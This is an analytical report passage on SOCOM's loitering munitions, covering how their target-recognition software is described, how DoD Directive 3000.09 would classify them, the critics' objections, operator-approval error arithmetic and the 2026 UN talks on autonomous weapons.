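
### "Aided", "automatic" and "engage"

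AeroVironment describes the Block 2's recognition software in several ways. On one web page, it first says the munition has "Automatic Target Recognition" that "autonomously detects and classifies" targets. Further down, it calls the feature "Aided Target Recognition" and says the electronics let the munition "detect, classify, and engage" targets. Its other page on the munition, *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, uses only "automatic" and mentions detecting and classifying but not engaging.

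"Aided" suggests that the software marks possible targets on the screen and a person judges them. "Automatic" means that the software finds and labels objects without help, though a person could still make every decision to attack. "Engage", taken literally, would mean that the munition carries out the whole sequence, including the attack.

That is probably not what AeroVironment meant. The datasheet for the same munition lists Tap-to-Target guidance and wave-off, which both assume that an operator is watching. Any guided weapon "engages" a target in the sense of flying into it, whoever picked the target. But the company does not state that an operator must approve each attack, or that the software cannot start one by itself. A customer would need to know whether the tap on the screen is a technical requirement or just the normal way to use the weapon.

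The pages also differ on what the software can recognise. The web page includes "personnel", while the datasheet mentions only vehicles, aircraft and vessels. This difference matters because a person's shape gives little indication of whether they are a combatant.

UVision is similarly unclear about the Hero-120. It advertises "man-in-the-loop control" but also says that onboard autonomy assists "dynamic retargeting", without explaining whether the software proposes a new target or switches to one.

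No maker appears to have published error rates for any of this software. UVision's claim that the Hero-120 lands within a metre refers to its "circular error probable", the radius around the aim point within which half the shots fall. This measures how close the munition lands to its aim point, so a direct hit on the wrong truck would still count as accurate.

Even a good classifier can produce many false alarms when real targets are rare. If software mislabels 1% of civilian trucks as military, then on a road with 500 civilian trucks and five military ones it would raise about five false alarms, as many as there are real targets. Without error rates measured in realistic terrain and weather, outsiders cannot tell how much checking the operator needs to do.

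Public records of official testing do not fill this gap. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) lists none of these munitions in its contents, where SOCOM's only entry is a small submarine. The office concentrates on large or high-priority programmes, so the munitions may still have been tested. Army Technology's *Hero Family of Loitering Munition Systems* reports that SOCOM's Hero-120SF finished its trials in November 2021 but gives no results.

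### Why SOCOM wants more automation

In its 2022 slides on Maritime Precision Engagement, the boat-launched programme, SOCOM called for a "man-in-the-loop" weapon but listed autonomy for "Reconnaissance, Surveillance, Target Acquisition" and navigation without GPS as future efforts. Target acquisition includes finding and identifying targets, so the plan was to automate much of the search. The slides do not propose letting the munition decide to attack. In 2023 officials told White that they were interested in automated target recognition for SOCOM's loitering munitions generally.

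Training is one reason. In 2024 Lancaster said that flying drones had proved harder than expected, and he asked industry for training systems or much simpler controls. Software that flies the aircraft and points out likely targets would reduce what each operator has to learn. Teledyne FLIR's spokesman, Joe Ailinger, says the Rogue 1 has already largely solved this problem and that an experienced drone operator can learn it in about 15 minutes. This doesn't contradict Lancaster, because Ailinger was describing people who can already fly drones, and Lancaster's problem was getting soldiers to that point. Learning the controls is also a small part of learning to identify a target under pressure.

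Jamming is the stronger reason to automate, and it supports automating more of the engagement. At SOF Week 2026 David Breede, SOCOM's deputy director of acquisition, asked, "How do I operate completely untethered to RF?" The operator's video and ability to wave off a strike depend on the radio-frequency (RF) link. According to HeliOps (2026), Breede raised two possible answers: full autonomy, and operators working forward without a connection to the rear. He added that users would have to trust a fully autonomous system to carry out a mission they could not watch.

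Breede was talking about unmanned systems in general, including ones that return and report, and did not announce a munition that picks its own targets. A munition could also handle some jamming by finishing an attack that an operator had already ordered. But if the link fails while the munition is still searching, no attack has been ordered, and it can return, crash, or attack something no operator has selected.

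Industry is already building software for this kind of use. In April 2026 Teledyne FLIR (2026) announced that Prism SKR, its targeting software for guided weapons including loitering munitions, had become a "closed-loop autonomy platform". It did not say that the Rogue 1 would use the software. The company has described a faster processor for the Rogue 1 Block 2, with capacity for target recognition, which was still in development when it unveiled the aircraft in May 2026.

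## Whether these munitions are autonomous weapons

Under US policy, the munitions SOCOM has bought are most likely semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator picks the target and software carries out the attack. A munition would no longer fit that category if it could pick a target by itself, for example after losing its radio link. Neither SOCOM nor the makers have published enough to rule out that any of them can do this. Critics also worry that an operator can approve a strike without the time or information to judge it.

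### The directive and its definitions

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). President Trump then ordered a new version within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The 2023 text is probably still in force, since *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the existing review process as current on 23 September.

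The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This holds even if an operator can override the weapon, so a munition that chose a vehicle and attacked it unless the operator stopped it would be an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The wave-off command on SOCOM's munitions therefore does not show that they are semi-autonomous.

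A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and steer the weapon in, but the operator must decide what to attack.

A "specific target group" is a particular set of things, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank. An operator who sends a munition after one convoy has therefore selected a target, but an operator who tells it to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley has not. This distinction is important for a weapon that can search for half an hour over ground its operator has never seen.

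The two definitions leave a gap, because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its users intend it to do. Software might be able to select targets even if the maker intends a person to do so. The review rules exempt a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously, so a dormant ability to select targets might escape review. In July 2026, Just Security also questioned whether the Pentagon's categories are detailed enough for different kinds of target groups and for new uses of AI.

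### Human judgment and senior review

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the phrase "human in the loop" is not in the 2023 version of the directive. It was not in the 2012 version either, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

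The standard sets some practical requirements. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the software performs. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input.

These duties also cover semi-autonomous weapons, and the directive names SOCOM's commander among the people responsible for them. Weapons bought through a fast-track process must still be tested. The commander must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. Williams's complaint that Special Forces teams rarely practise with loitering munitions is therefore relevant to whether SOCOM meets the standard, even if all its munitions are plainly semi-autonomous.

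Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
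- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

SOCOM's loitering munitions are lethal and built for attack, so the only exemption that could cover them is the one for semi-autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

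SOCOM has to submit its own weapons for review, so it makes the first judgment about whether a weapon needs one, though it can ask a Pentagon working group for advice. The arrangement depends on SOCOM classifying its weapons correctly, and GAO has found that the civilian office overseeing its purchases has limited access to them. Programmes should at least have to document why a weapon is exempt, because the directive calls for Pentagon buying rules that require this.

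No such documents for SOCOM's munitions seem to be public. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. SOCOM had by then ordered the Switchblade 600 for its boat experiments, so the Pentagon presumably did not regard that version as an autonomous weapon needing approval.

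That is weak evidence about later versions. The directive requires a senior review when a modification turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one. Adding software that only points out targets would not require this review, but SOCOM would still have to test the change. Wood and Hamilton explain that such testing is hard because small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are difficult to trace, and because testing one version can take longer than building the next.

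### Applying the definitions

The table classifies the ways an attack might unfold.

| What happens | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks a vehicle on the screen and the munition tracks it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software proposes a target and the operator approves it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The link fails and the munition continues towards the vehicle the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
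| The link fails and the munition chooses a target itself | Autonomous | Yes |

An operator using AeroVironment's Tap-to-Target guidance picks a vehicle on the screen. If the tracker jumps to a neighbouring truck during the dive, the munition has malfunctioned but is still not an autonomous weapon. The directive calls the result an "unintended engagement".

A munition whose software proposes a target is semi-autonomous if it keeps circling when the operator does nothing, and autonomous if it attacks. It is unclear from the makers' wording which the Switchblade 600 Block 2 and the Hero-120 would do.

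A munition that loses its link to the operator is harder to classify. If it flies on towards a vehicle the operator has already chosen, it resembles a "fire and forget" missile, which the directive counts as semi-autonomous. The rule about breaking off or getting operator input still applies, but without a link the munition cannot get that input. It would have to detect for itself that the attack no longer fits what the operator intended, and it may be unable to detect, for example, that a pedestrian has walked up to the target.

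If the munition loses its link while searching and then attacks, it has selected the target itself, unless the operator had already assigned it a specific group of targets, such as one convoy. The AeroVironment patent described earlier includes an option to dive automatically once the aircraft's targeting criteria are met. If those criteria described a class of vehicle, that design would be autonomous.

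There is no public evidence that SOCOM's munitions work this way, and there is some reason to doubt it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) concludes that no drone yet fielded handles everything from navigation to choosing the target, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Three facts would settle the question for each model: what it does by default when the link fails, whether a team can change that setting, and whether its software can start an attack without an operator's command.

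In the same CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should cover command software that chooses targets and directs weapons, as well as the munition itself. If such software assigned a truck to a Switchblade and ordered the attack with no person involved, the munition would only be following an order, but the system as a whole would have selected and engaged a target. The directive's definition arguably covers this already, since it depends on what a weapon system does. AeroVironment sells software called AV_Halo COMMAND for coordinating its drones, but Bondar and Mande do not claim that it chooses targets.

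### The critics and the replies

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, academics who study autonomy in weapons, argue that loitering munitions have already eroded human control over individual targeting decisions. An operator is still involved, but software does more of the work leading up to the decision. The usual reply is that the operator can call off the attack, which is an advantage over artillery and most missiles. But to do so, the operator needs a working link and must notice the problem in time, and by then someone or something has already chosen the target.

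The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Supporters of loitering munitions can answer that a small warhead and live video may spare bystanders. If a team has correctly identified a gunman on a roof, a Switchblade 300 will probably endanger fewer neighbours than an artillery shell. This argument is much weaker when the team has misidentified the target. It also depends on the munition replacing a heavier weapon, but a team that carries its own loitering munitions may attack where it would once have held back. SOCOM does not appear to publish strike data that would show which happens more often.

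Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having rules, but called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which worked on the review with the organisation, warned that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. Horowitz's description partly supports their reading. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and instead sets requirements.

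The Pentagon answers that existing law already binds whoever uses the weapon. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". American forces must also carry out a separate legal review of new weapons, a requirement Wood and Hamilton date to 1974. Reviewers assess whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, but they do not monitor its use in the field. The law of war also does not specify how long an operator must look at a screen or what rate of false alarms is acceptable. The critics are more convincing about these gaps than when they suggest that the directive imposes no real limits.

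Congress may turn part of the directive into law without closing that gap. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS found that the draft does not explain what that judgment would involve. The draft would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, but this requirement might not cover a semi-autonomous munition that hit the wrong truck.

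These arguments concern loitering munitions, autonomous weapons or the directive in general, and none is a finding about SOCOM's purchases. Williams does criticise how special operations forces handle these weapons, but on the grounds that teams get too few of them.

### Does approval amount to judgment?

An invented example shows how much can depend on the operator. A munition searches a road with 100 vehicles, five of them hostile. Its software flags as hostile 95% of the hostile vehicles and 10% of the rest. On average it flags 4.75 hostile vehicles and 9.5 harmless ones, so only one flag in three is correct.

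An operator who accepted the first flag would therefore attack the wrong vehicle two times out of three. The software makes careful checking easier by cutting the number of vehicles to check from 100 to about 14. If the operator kept every correct flag and rejected 80% of the false ones, about 71% of the remaining flags would be right. To reach 90%, the operator would have to reject about 94% of the false flags.

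Time may be less of an obstacle than it first appears, because each munition strikes only once and the operator can stop at the first flag that holds up. On average, that means checking two or three flags. The Switchblade 300 has no listed recognition software, but as an illustration, its search times would allow about a minute per flag at full range and more than five minutes at 10 km. A minute is long enough to look closely at a truck, but perhaps not to find someone who knows who owns it.

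The operator also looks at the same picture that misled the software. A check is most useful when it draws on other information, though several sources can still be wrong together. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

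Ramos nevertheless argues that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks software can match the shape but cannot work out the child's intention. The firefight fits this argument poorly because a person made the mistake, and Ramos acknowledges that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story supports using software to check an operator's choice at least as strongly as it supports keeping software out of the decision.

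Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. By that reasoning, SOCOM could automate the munitions on its boats more safely than those its ground teams might use in a town, though coastal waters full of fishing boats would be nearly as difficult.

Operators who approve the software's suggested targets are exercising judgment only if they have enough time and information to refuse, and sometimes do refuse. SOCOM could measure this in exercises by mixing false targets with real ones and recording how often operators reject the suggestions. It does not appear to have published such results.

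### The UN talks

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The countries belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text. Most states wanted it to be legally binding, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and the meeting left the question open. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

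The timetable is close to one that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed in October. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Schialer wanted 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had pressed for a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, which Løvold treats as a sign of broad support for controls. The vote does not bind the United States, and a protocol would bind only the states that join it.

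States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, so it is too early to tell whether the rules would cover SOCOM's munitions. Under wording close to the American definition, they would cover a munition that chose its own target after losing its link to the operator, but not one that attacked a target the operator had selected with a tap. The Red Cross uses a similar test, so its proposal would probably give the same result, with an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One of AeroVironment's web pages lists "personnel" among the things the Switchblade 600 Block 2 can recognise, so whether the ban would apply to that model could depend on whether its software can start an attack by itself.

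Munitions that propose targets for an operator to approve are the hardest to classify. An agreement that covered only weapons acting without a person would exclude them. An agreement that also set standards for human control, such as a minimum amount of information or time before approval, could affect how SOCOM's teams use them, but only if the United States accepted it.
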